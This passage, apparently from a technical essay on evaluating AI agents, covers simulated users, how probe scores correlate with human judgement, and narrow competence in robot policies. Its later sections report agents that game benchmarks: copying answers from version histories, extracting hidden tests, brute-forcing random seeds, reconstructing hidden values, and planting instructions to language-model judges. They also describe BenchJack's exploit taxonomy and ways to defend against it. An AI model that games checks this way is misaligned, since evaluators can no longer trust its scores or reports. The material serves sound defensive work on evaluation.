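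Employment is itself a proxy for what people ask agents to do. Lawyers may give agents a very different mix of tasks from the one they do themselves, so a benchmark could match the labour market and still misrepresent the mix of tasks that users give agents. Checking that would require a sample of real requests.

### Simulated users and real ones

Many benchmarks now add dialogue with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The simulated customer has a goal, such as booking a flight, and the agent has to follow company policy while using the company's database. A checker compares the final state of the database with the expected one. The simulated customer can answer questions, which a Playroom script could not, but the score also depends on how realistically the model plays a customer.

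*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. It kept the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, and the same 165 tasks, and also tried 31 language models as customers. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 per cent. The highest of many results will be partly luck, but with three human conversations for each task, the standard error of the human figure is only about 2 percentage points.

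Simulated customers were easier to serve than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent for people, and only 1.0 per cent were short, compared with 29.0 per cent for people. The models often gave names, order numbers and dates at the start, while people tended to say they needed help and wait for questions. An agent that is bad at asking for missing details would be penalised little for it with simulated customers. When something went wrong, people complained, while the models more often politely tried another approach.

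Both success rates come from τ-bench's own checker, but the human customers thought that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had been successful. The gap between 63.6 and 77.8 per cent is still informative because the same checker was used for people and models, but neither number is a reliable estimate of how many customers got what they wanted.

An agent can score lower or higher with simulated customers than with real people, depending on the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent and the simulated customer both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60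 per cent of simulated runs, its success rate with people was 39.0 per cent.

Part of the difference on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so some of the tasks with no successes were bound to look easier when retried. The comparison still shows that an average can hide errors. Across the six levels, the simulated success rate is 50 per cent by design and the rate with US participants was 45.2 per cent, a gap of about 5 points, but the gaps at individual levels averaged 15.1 points.

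The choice of simulator also changed the score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. That 9-point difference could easily reverse the ranking of two agents whose developers used different simulators.

A single simulated customer can't represent the variety of real ones. Among US participants, Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after they accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. For participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were smaller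 and could have been due to chance.

Making simulators more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one simulator, based on GPT-5-mini, to make it behave more like the human customers. Some features improved, but in a 50-task trial its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four smaller models trained to imitate users or human behaviour also did worse than the best general-purpose ones. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, but it measures only whether the simulator follows its task instructions. A simulator could pass that test and still behave unlike a person, for example by giving every order number in its first message.

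Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the agents rank in the same order. The dialect results suggest that this smaller test should vary the people as well as the tasks, because an agent that leads among speakers of Standard American English might not lead among other customers.

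## Whether probe scores predict human judgement

The six templates fit only about 18 per cent of the human instructions in DeepMind's list, but a narrow test can still be useful if it ranks agents in the same order as people do. A researcher choosing between ten versions of a network needs the right order more than the exact success rates. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* checks the rankings from three cheaper measures by comparing each with live interactive evaluation.

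### The 2022 comparison

The group used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same agents. One ranks the agents from best to worst on each measure and takes the difference *d* between each agent's two ranks. With *n* agents and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It depends only on the order of the agents, not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

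| Measure | Rank correlation with interactive evaluation | p-value | Pairs of agents in the same order as people put them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.46 | .045 | about 66% |
| Probes | 0.64 | .003 | about 73% |
| Standardised Test Suite (STS) | 0.81 | below .001 | about 81% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes scores are roughly normally distributed. Guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right, so the probes fall about midway between guessing and perfect agreement. The STS, in which people rate how agents continue recorded situations, did best.

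### Why the signal weakens among better agents

According to the paper, log probabilities and probe scores quickly show whether an agent will be particularly bad, but above a certain level of competence they become too noisy to trust. A single correlation for all the agents can hide this. In an extreme hypothetical case, the probes rank the five weakest of 19 agents last, in the right order, and the other 14 at random. The correlation would still be 0.60 on average, close to the published 0.64, even though the scores would be no help in choosing among the 14 better agents. Most decisions late in a project are about agents like those 14.

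Running more episodes probably wouldn't make the probes much better at predicting human judgement. If the group ran 1,000 episodes of each probe, as it typically did in 2020, the average over six probes had a standard error of at most 0.65 percentage points. Most of the noise must therefore come from real differences between what the probes test and what people ask for. Weak agents fail at things that almost every request involves, such as steering across a room or recognising a ball, and a probe detects these failures as well as a person does. Once agents can do these things, they differ more in abilities that the probes leave out. In the STS results, for example, most of the agents were bad at arranging objects, which no probe tests.

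The effect of similar agents can be put in numbers. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of the agents' success rates with people, and *e* the spread of the errors a probe makes in estimating them. If the errors are unrelated to the success rates, the ordinary correlation between the two is

σ / √(σ² + e²).

When *e* is 5 percentage points, the correlation is 0.97 for a varied group of agents (σ = 20) but 0.62 for a group of similar agents (σ = 4), even though the probe is equally accurate for both.

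### The better agreement in 2020

Two years earlier, the same group had reported that its evaluation methods, from simple automatic scores to live sessions with people, generally ranked agents similarly, and that probe scores tended to correlate well with human evaluation. The figures in the table below support this. The probe scores are plain averages over the six probes, and the human judgements come from people who watched recordings of the agents, about 10,000 episodes for each agent.

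| Agent | Average probe score | Judged successful by people |
|---|---|---|
| BGR·A, the best agent | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| The same without replayed human instructions in training | 52.0% | 46.8% |
| Behavioural cloning with extra learning tasks | 44.5% | 37.3% |
| Plain behavioural cloning | 27.7% | 20.1% |
| Plain behavioural cloning, blind | 19.5% | 2.3% |
| Plain behavioural cloning, no language input | 7.3% | under 5% |

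The top four agents are in the same order in both columns. The rank correlation is 1 or 0.94, depending on which of the bottom two agents people rated lower. Live sessions with four agents produced the same order as the recordings.

However, these agents differed greatly. Each of the top four had at least one training method that the next one lacked, and the success rates people gave them were about 10 to 17 points apart, so even a crude test would probably have ranked them correctly. The agents in the 2022 comparison were variants of a single design, so the two results don't contradict each other.

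Probe scores can also contain large errors even when they rank agents in the same order as people do. The blind agent passed almost a fifth of the probe episodes, because guessing works fairly well on Exist and Count, but it satisfied people in only 2.3 per cent of cases. In 2020, the researchers already expected probes to agree less with human intuitions as tasks became more complex.

### How much 19 agents can show

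The published p-values imply that the 2022 comparison used about 19 agents. The usual test for a rank correlation calculates

t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)),

and with ρ = 0.64 and *n* = 19 this gives a p-value of .003. With 20 agents it would round to .002. The p-value for log probabilities also fits 19 within rounding.

With so few agents, the correlations are very uncertain. The standard approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of 0.26 to 0.85 for the probes, 0.01 to 0.76 for log probabilities and, if the group used the same agents, 0.56 to 0.92 for the STS. These intervals are slightly too narrow because the approximation was designed for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

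The intervals for the probes and the STS overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the STS is better, because both were compared with the same human scores and chance errors in those scores affect both correlations in similar ways. Testing the difference properly also requires the correlation between the STS and the probes. This must be above 0.64, since the paper reports that probe scores agreed more closely with the STS than with interactive evaluation. A standard test of the difference between 0.81 and 0.64 gives a p-value of about .15 if that correlation was 0.7, about .09 if it was 0.8, and the usual .05 only if it was around 0.86. The STS is therefore probably the better predictor, but 19 agents are too few to be confident.

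The evidence that probes are better than log probabilities is weaker still. The paper gives a p-value of .35 for the correlation between the two measures, which with 19 agents implies a correlation of about 0.23, positive or negative. Using that estimate, the same test gives a p-value of about .4 for the difference between their correlations with interactive evaluation (0.64 for probes and 0.46 for log probabilities). Because the two measures agree so little, they may be more useful together. If their correlation is positive, the best weighted combination would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with interactive evaluation. That figure is optimistic because the weights would be fitted to the same 19 agents, but combining the scores takes almost no extra computation.

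Noise in the interactive evaluation lowers every correlation with it, but the STS's correlation of 0.81 limits how much of the probes' shortfall this can explain. Even if noise is the only reason the STS scored 0.81 rather than 1, removing it would raise the probes' correlation from 0.64 to only about 0.79 (0.64 / 0.81).

The STS also had an advantage because its designers deliberately chose scenario categories close to the prompts they used in interactive evaluation, and people judged the outcome in both. The designers also point out that researchers can choose or remove scenarios based on how they affect the correlation. Anyone who does this should check the result on agents that weren't used to make the choice, because with only 19 agents some scenarios will improve the correlation by chance.

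The statistics also treat the 19 agents as independent examples, but all were based on the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA), the behavioural-cloning agent from the 2021 paper. The appendix describes variants including MIA trained on a quarter or a sixteenth of the data, MIA without vision, smaller and larger versions, and versions that process language differently. The largest was too slow for live sessions, so it can't have contributed to the correlations with interactive evaluation. Nineteen related agents provide less evidence about agents in general than 19 unrelated designs would, and the intervals don't account for this.

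Finally, the ranking depends on what people ask. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared agents trained on replayed human instructions with agents trained on instructions from a second network that imitated human setters. The two kinds did about equally well in live sessions and on an earlier set of STS scenarios, but the agents trained on imitated instructions did significantly worse on scenarios taken from sessions where people were trying to challenge the agent. A probe could therefore predict human judgement well in one of these settings and badly in another.

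### A good correlation can still mislead

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* argues that the probe could still be "gamed" even if further testing confirmed and improved the correlation. In the paper's example, a test of moving objects correlates well with interactive evaluation. Somebody then designs an agent by hand to do well on that test, leaving out every ability the test doesn't require, including language. The agent scores high but would be severely limited in most interactions with a person because it can't answer a question.

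This agent really does move the objects, so it isn't exploiting a mistake in the checker. The problem is narrow competence, meaning that the agent has the tested skill but lacks the wider abilities the test was supposed to indicate.

The two scores were correlated because the same causes improved both. Training on more human recordings makes an agent better at both lifting things and answering questions, and so does using a larger network, up to a point. Lifting is therefore a sign of general ability among agents that differ mainly in data and size. A hand-built agent gets its lifting skill from another source, so its lifting score doesn't indicate anything about its language ability.

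A simple model makes this clearer. Let *g* be an agent's general ability, *s* its extra skill at the probe and *u* its extra skill at everything else that people care about. The probe score is *g* + *s* and the human score is *g* + *u*. If the three vary independently from agent to agent, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5, the correlation between the scores is

100 / √((100 + 25)(100 + 25)) = 0.8.

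Now suppose developers compete on the probe, using different methods with varying success, so that the standard deviation of *s* rises to 20. The correlation drops to 100 / √((100 + 400)(100 + 25)) = 0.4, even though only the agents have changed, not the probe, the people or the way they judge.

Using several probes makes this harder, but six are not enough to prevent it. An agent that moved perfectly but couldn't speak would score 1 on Go, Lift and Position and 0 on the three question probes. Its average would be 0.50, higher than that of the 2020 agent that combined behavioural cloning with extra learning tasks. If it also answered questions as well as the blind agent did, which takes no understanding of the room, its average would be 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the best agent of 2020.

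A training method that rewards probe scores might unintentionally produce a similar agent, even if no honest researcher would build one.

### Training on the probes' own rewards

For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in 2022, DeepMind's researchers trained some agents by reinforcement learning on the six probes themselves, with the scripted checkers supplying the reward. They never otherwise used probe scores as a reward. The paper labels the agents trained this way as also using behavioural cloning, so they apparently learned from human recordings too.

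These agents did well on the probes but scored poorly when people rated their attempts at the 162 recorded scenarios. The paper's main agents, which learned from a model of human feedback, improved both on the probes and in people's judgement. In these results, a high probe score therefore did not reliably predict how people would judge an agent.

The researchers' presumed explanation is that agents trained on the scripted rewards cannot generalise to the variety of human interactions in the scenarios. This is plausible because the probes give instructions in a fixed synthetic form, while people's wording varies widely. Lift episodes also end at the pick-up, so an agent trained on them would get no practice at what comes next.

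But the agents might also have lost abilities they had learned from human recordings, because the probes didn't reward keeping them. If the agents never learned to generalise, training on many more kinds of probe might help. If they forgot, researchers could give the human recordings more weight during training. Scoring the agents on human scenarios at intervals during training would help to show which happened, since their success would fall if they were forgetting.

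Separating the scenarios that match a probe from the rest would also help. About 30 of the instructions fit a template, by the count in the previous section. If the agents did well on those and badly on the others, the main problem would be that the probes cover too few kinds of instruction. If they did badly on both, even a "lift" instruction in a person's words would be too different from the "lift" task in the probe.

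The experiment is a limited test of the general argument. Its evidence comes from recorded scenarios, not live sessions, although the paper describes the agents as struggling "when interacting with humans". The scenarios were also deliberately hard. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can score well on all six probes, including the three that require language, without people rating it highly.

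### Choosing agents by their probe scores

Selecting agents by their probe scores is a milder way of favouring those that suit the probes. In 2020, the DeepMind team used probe scores to choose between two training runs and to pick a stopping point. This selection couldn't teach the agents anything, because it only chose among agents that ordinary training had already produced.

If a researcher picks the top scorer among 19 agents on probes that correlate at 0.64 with human judgement, and the scores are roughly normal, the chosen agent will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in human judgement. Picking by human judgement itself would give about 1.8. Selecting by probe score is therefore much better than choosing at random, but the winner will usually be further above the mean on the probes than in human judgement. The advantage over random choice shrinks when the candidates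 are all good, because the correlation is weakest among good agents.

Luck probably had little effect on the 2020 scores. If two equally good agents each go through 1,000 episodes of every probe, the higher of the two averages overstates its agent's true rate by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Picking the best of 50 equally good moments to stop would add at most about 1.5 points. The gaps between neighbouring agents in the 2020 table were between 5 and 17 points, and the team selected every kind of agent in the same way. Running fresh episodes after making the choice removes this bias, but not a preference for agents whose strengths happen to match the probes, which only a different test can reveal.

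### Robot policies that learn the test scene

Newer evidence of narrow competence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks widely used to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A typical instruction is "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and code checks whether the final state is correct. The LIBERO studies compare scores across versions of a task without asking people to judge, so they test whether a score generalises, not whether it matches human judgement.

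Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test tasks are the same as the training tasks. The instruction, objects, surroundings and success condition don't change, and the objects' starting positions move so little that a viewer can't see the difference. The Playroom probes were stricter in this respect, because each episode took place in a newly generated room.

Zhou and colleagues tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on altered versions of the tasks, with 50 episodes per task. The models had succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the standard versions. They failed almost completely when objects started in different places or when the task changed slightly, even if the new task combined familiar parts. One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

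Their other examples suggest that the models had learned a movement for each scene. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. The instruction "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction.

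The standard scores also did not show a difference between the models. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time after the objects were moved, while the other two models fell to zero. When every model scores above 90 per cent, the scores barely distinguish a better one, much as the Playhouse probes stopped distinguishing between the stronger agents.

Later results are less extreme. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven aspects of the same tasks, including camera position, lighting, instruction wording and object layout. Under its usual protocol, which *DIVA* (2026) describes, a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and then attempts 10,030 variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.75 per cent of standard episodes and 80.03 per cent of the variants. Its success rate was 94.9 per cent with altered lighting and 83.9 per cent with reworded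 instructions, but only 65.7 per cent with a moved camera and 60.8 per cent when the arm started in a different pose. Some kinds of change are harder than others, so these rates don't show which ability is weakest. But a policy with a high standard score no longer necessarily fails when the task changes.

An average over many kinds of change can still hide a failure on one of them. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a policy that scored 69.7 per cent overall on the LIBERO-Plus variants. It scored 88.6 per cent with reworded instructions, no worse than with the original wording, but only 9.8 per cent when the camera moved. The overall score would badly mislead anyone planning to mount the camera differently.

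Even an unchanged score after rewording is hard to interpret. In this policy, a planning component processes the new wording before it reaches the part that controls the arm. But a policy that ignores instructions would be just as stable, and Zhou and colleagues think this explains much of the apparent robustness in their results. A nonsense instruction is a simple control, because a policy that depends on the words should fail. DeepMind used an agent without language input for the same purpose in the Playroom, and the agent's low average score showed that an agent couldn't do well on those probes without reading the instructions.

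The equivalent control for sight is to withhold the images, as DeepMind did with its blind agent. Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, a test of planning household tasks, varies details such as whether a mug is clean or dirty, so the same instruction can require different steps. Most of the models Microsoft tested more than doubled their success rates when they received images instead of only text. On some earlier benchmarks, agents did reasonably well without vision because they could learn what had gone wrong from written error messages.

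Developers can also train for the altered tests, which brings back the original problem. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps every LIBERO task the same but changes the robot's set-up in eleven ways, including the camera mounting, the strength of the motors' response and the shape of the gripper pads. Across nine models, training on visual changes did not help with faults that left the camera images unchanged. A policy trained to score well with moved cameras and new lighting might therefore still drop the salad dressing when the motors respond slightly more weakly.

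## Passing the check without doing the task

Some agents pass a test without having the tested skill. In a well-known example, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another, as described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. As AI safety researchers usually tell the story, one version of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's underside, which is one brick's height above the table when the brick is stacked. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised its underside to about the right height without stacking it.

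The stacking condition in the paper's appendix is harder to satisfy by flipping a brick. It requires a point near the centre of the first brick to be inside a small virtual box just above the second brick, and flipping a brick on the table hardly moves its centre.

The flipped brick is an unearned pass, a run that satisfies the checker even though the agent bypassed the intended task. An agent with narrow competence does have the tested skill. Testing more skills would expose narrow competence, but the flipped brick would still count as stacked until somebody changed the checker.

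An agent that carried a ball past a bed would also pass the Position probe without doing the task, if the probe's code follows the published rule. But agents in the Playroom, even those that DeepMind trained on the probes' rewards, could not reach the checker itself. By contrast, agents that work on computers can open files, run programs and often use the internet, and the checker may be on the same machine.

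### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases of agents raising their scores without doing the task. They sorted the causes into eight classes:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the checker share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code |
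| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Running the agent's data | The checker executes part of the agent's answer as code | AgentBench does this in its database tasks |
| Instructions to the judge | A language-model judge may obey text in the agent's answer | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
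| Weak string matching | The checker looks only for certain words or numbers | One long list of common answers passes many WebArena tasks |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The checker tests something other than success at the task | MLE-bench doesn't treat a crash in its scoring code as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The checker accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a folder that the agent can write to |
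| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench gives one component control over the host machine's containers |

A Playroom probe could have had weak string matching or a gap in its logic, but most of the other flaws depend on what an agent can do with a computer. Some are harmless alone. For example, internet access helps an agent cheat only if the answer is online. But several minor flaws can combine to let an agent pass without doing the task.

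### Near-perfect scores with no task solved

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an automated auditor, to find such flaws before an agent does. BenchJack directs an AI coding agent through a benchmark's code. It first works out how the benchmark runs, where it calculates scores and where the tested agent's output reaches the checker. It then searches for the eight kinds of flaw with the help of ordinary code-scanning tools. Finally, it writes a program that takes the tested agent's place and tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks.

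This program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test. If it gets a high score under these rules, the flaw is real and has a measurable effect.

The researchers audited ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. Together they contain 8,614 tasks, more than half of them in NetArena. BenchJack's programs achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. They scored below 90 per cent on the tenth, AgentBench, because it combines several kinds of task.

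The audit found 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in its benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how easy a benchmark is to cheat. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output each contributed to the main exploit in four benchmarks, because one such flaw can make every task exploitable.

These scores show what the benchmarks allow, not what ordinary agents do. BenchJack reads the evaluation code first, which an agent under test may not be able to do. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker that saw only the task descriptions could cheat on 16 per cent of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. Differences between the benchmarks may explain some of the gap, but knowing the checker's code probably helps a great deal.

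Agents sometimes cheat without being told to. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61 per cent.

How often a model cheats also depends on the test. In a 2025 study cited by Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4 per cent of runs on one set of research tasks and 0.7 per cent on a set of software tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring function in the research tasks.

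### A tuned program and an empty summary

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the problem into three steps. The test exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads people about the agent's ability. They separate the steps because an agent may ignore a shortcut or use one without gaining points.

One case comes from a Terminal-Bench task based on CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. The agent had to write one strong program. The checker ran 100 consecutive rounds against each opponent, and each program could keep a small private memory between rounds. The agent noticed this and wrote a program that alternated between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, recorded which one won more often, and used that one for the rest of the match.

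Shao and colleagues count the score as misleading because the program was tuned to this schedule and wouldn't do as well if the opponent changed or the memory was cleared. That is debatable, because private memory is a feature of the game and adapting to an opponent could count as good play. The instruction was to write a strong program, which could mean strong in this match or strong in general. A checker with changing opponents would have settled the question.

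Luo and colleagues describe a clearer case from another run on Terminal-Bench's CoreWars task. GPT-5.6 Sol read the simulator's code and found that the contents of the competing programs determined the simulator's random numbers. The agent added a value that had no effect on how its program played, tried about thirty versions of that value, and kept the one that happened to win most often, which raised the program's score without improving its play.

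In the second case from Shao and colleagues, a WildClawBench task asked for a summary of a book chapter. The agent opened the chapter, read it and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring code gave it full marks without any exploit by the agent.

The record of this run contains no evidence that the agent was trying to deceive anyone, and a search for suspicious commands would have found nothing. A score can therefore be misleading even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive and takes no action aimed at the checker.

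Where a fair comparison is available, Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

where the first score includes the benefit of the shortcut and the second is for the same task without it. For the empty summary, G is 1.00, the largest possible value on a scale from 0 to 1. The other four comparisons range from 0.447 to 0.859. The researchers could calculate G only for cases that they or others had already identified as serious, so these figures don't show how inflated a typical score is.

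The 0.447 figure comes from Frontier Science, a set of research questions based on published papers. The audit judged the score misleading in 331 of 494 passing runs, usually because the agent had found the original paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the others. The questions were meant to test whether the agent could derive the answer itself, and looking up the paper doesn't show that, though it is a normal part of research.

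### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work for ten hours without stopping, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The test contains over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

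METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted such runs:

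| Rule for cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An agent may cheat on a task it could have completed honestly, so counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate the estimate.

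Leaving out the cheating runs avoids this assumption but discards evidence selectively. It left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of continuous work. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

A small change in success on long tasks can move the time horizon a long way. Suppose the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

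p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a model that completes 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. If cheating raises the success rate to 85 per cent, the horizon becomes about 290 hours. These are invented numbers, but they show how a score that hasn't quite doubled can produce a result 25 times as large. The higher estimate also applies to tasks far longer than any in the test.

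METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Controls that should score nothing

METR had to decide how to count cheating after it had happened. To help prevent cheating, Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes of flaw into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, the handling of the agent's output, language-model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. The seventh covers whether the benchmark's authors have reviewed the scoring code as an attacker would and attacked the whole system before release.

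Someone has to work through the list again for every benchmark and every revision. BenchJack automates much of this work, and the measured results come from BenchJack, not from people using the list by hand.

One of the easiest checks is to run a do-nothing agent, which gives an empty response to every task. According to the checklist, if this agent scores above zero on a task, the task's evaluation logic is flawed. This check would have caught the empty summary before anyone tested a real agent. The start-state checks in Position and FACET serve the same purpose.

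A random agent shows how much of a score can come from luck. In the Playroom, it could grab things and wander around, which would show how often an X ends up near a Y by accident. If this happened in 2 per cent of episodes, about 150 episodes would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Neither control would have found the tuned CoreWars program or most of BenchJack's exploits, because these require deliberate action. A score of zero for both controls is therefore only a minimum requirement.

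### Keeping the checker and the answers out of reach

According to the checklist's isolation questions, the author should run the evaluation code outside the agent's environment, keep reference answers out of the agent's files and copy the finished work elsewhere before checking it. If the evaluation code has to run on the agent's machine, the agent shouldn't have permission to change that code. According to the permissions questions, the author should also block internet addresses that the task doesn't need.

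Wang and colleagues tested how well such repairs work when added later. A coding agent received BenchJack's exploit for each benchmark and tried to fix the flaw. The original exploit then failed almost completely on nearly all the benchmarks. But when BenchJack searched the repaired versions for new exploits, only four repairs had reduced the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

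The four benchmarks with better results, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, already had better isolation or more structured scoring. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10 per cent of their tasks were still vulnerable, and BenchJack could no longer cheat on any task in WebArena or OSWorld. The researchers concluded that the author has to redesign a benchmark if the agent and the checker run in the same process.

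A result of zero means only that this attacker found no more ways to cheat. The same coding system attacked and repaired the checker, so it could have missed the same flaw in both roles. A repair can also make the checker too strict. A checker that rejects everything would be impossible to cheat, so Luo and colleagues also check that an honest agent can still pass.

In one of the three repair cases, agents had found the solution to a programming task in the project's version history. Removing it from the history stopped the exploit, and agents in new runs passed honestly. The solution's identifier also appeared in a settings field that the test software never used, so editing only that field would have looked like a repair without stopping the exploit.

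In another case, the task was to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded the original, each from a different place. Blocking one address wouldn't have been enough, so the researchers cut off external network access. Each model then had three new attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded. The model did so without cheating, so the task was still solvable, but it had become much harder.

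The remaining case shows that repeating an old exploit is not enough to test a repair. The researchers had removed a protected test from the version history, and the recorded command for reading it no longer worked. But a readable copy remained elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, no agent in the next set of runs reached the protected material, and one passed honestly.

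This is encouraging but weak evidence that no route was left. If an agent has a one-in-seven chance of finding a remaining copy on each attempt, eight attempts will all miss it about 29 per cent of the time, and it takes about 20 attempts to bring that below 5 per cent. More capable agents may also find routes that the tested ones missed, so the result applies only to the agents and number of attempts in the test.

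### Hidden tests and changing conditions

Isolation doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting patterns in the task itself. Shao and colleagues describe a test of causal discovery, in which the agent must work out from data which variables influence others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the shortcut. Shuffling the variables removes the shortcut. The submitted program would have looked like ordinary statistics to a reviewer who didn't know about the ordering.

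In a second example, the agent had to learn by trial and error which of several options gave the highest rewards. The test generated its random rewards from a predictable seed, the number that determines the whole sequence. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds, found the right one, and then picked the best option every time. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a legitimate method. A secret seed that is too large to guess would prevent this.

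The researchers deliberately built both examples to test the audit method, so the examples show that these shortcuts can work but not how common they are.

Timing tests need varied inputs for a similar reason. In another of the constructed examples, the test ran a program three times to warm up and then measured its speed on the same inputs. The program had stored the answers during the warm-up, so the test measured only the time needed to look them up. With new inputs, the program would have had to do the calculation again.

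Keeping tests hidden doesn't help much if the agent can learn their contents from its scores. Shao and colleagues cite a case from the benchmark EdgeBench in which an agent received a separate error measurement for each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, it used these measurements to reconstruct the hidden values, which inflated its score by 0.835. Task designers can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or giving less detailed feedback.

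Random conditions can also let an agent raise its score through luck. In another EdgeBench case, an agent played NetHack 311 times under changing conditions and took advantage of its luckiest results. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 311 equally good attempts will on average be almost three standard deviations above the mean. A benchmark that varies its conditions should therefore average the attempts or fix their number beforehand, instead of reporting the best one.

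### Reviewing the runs that passed

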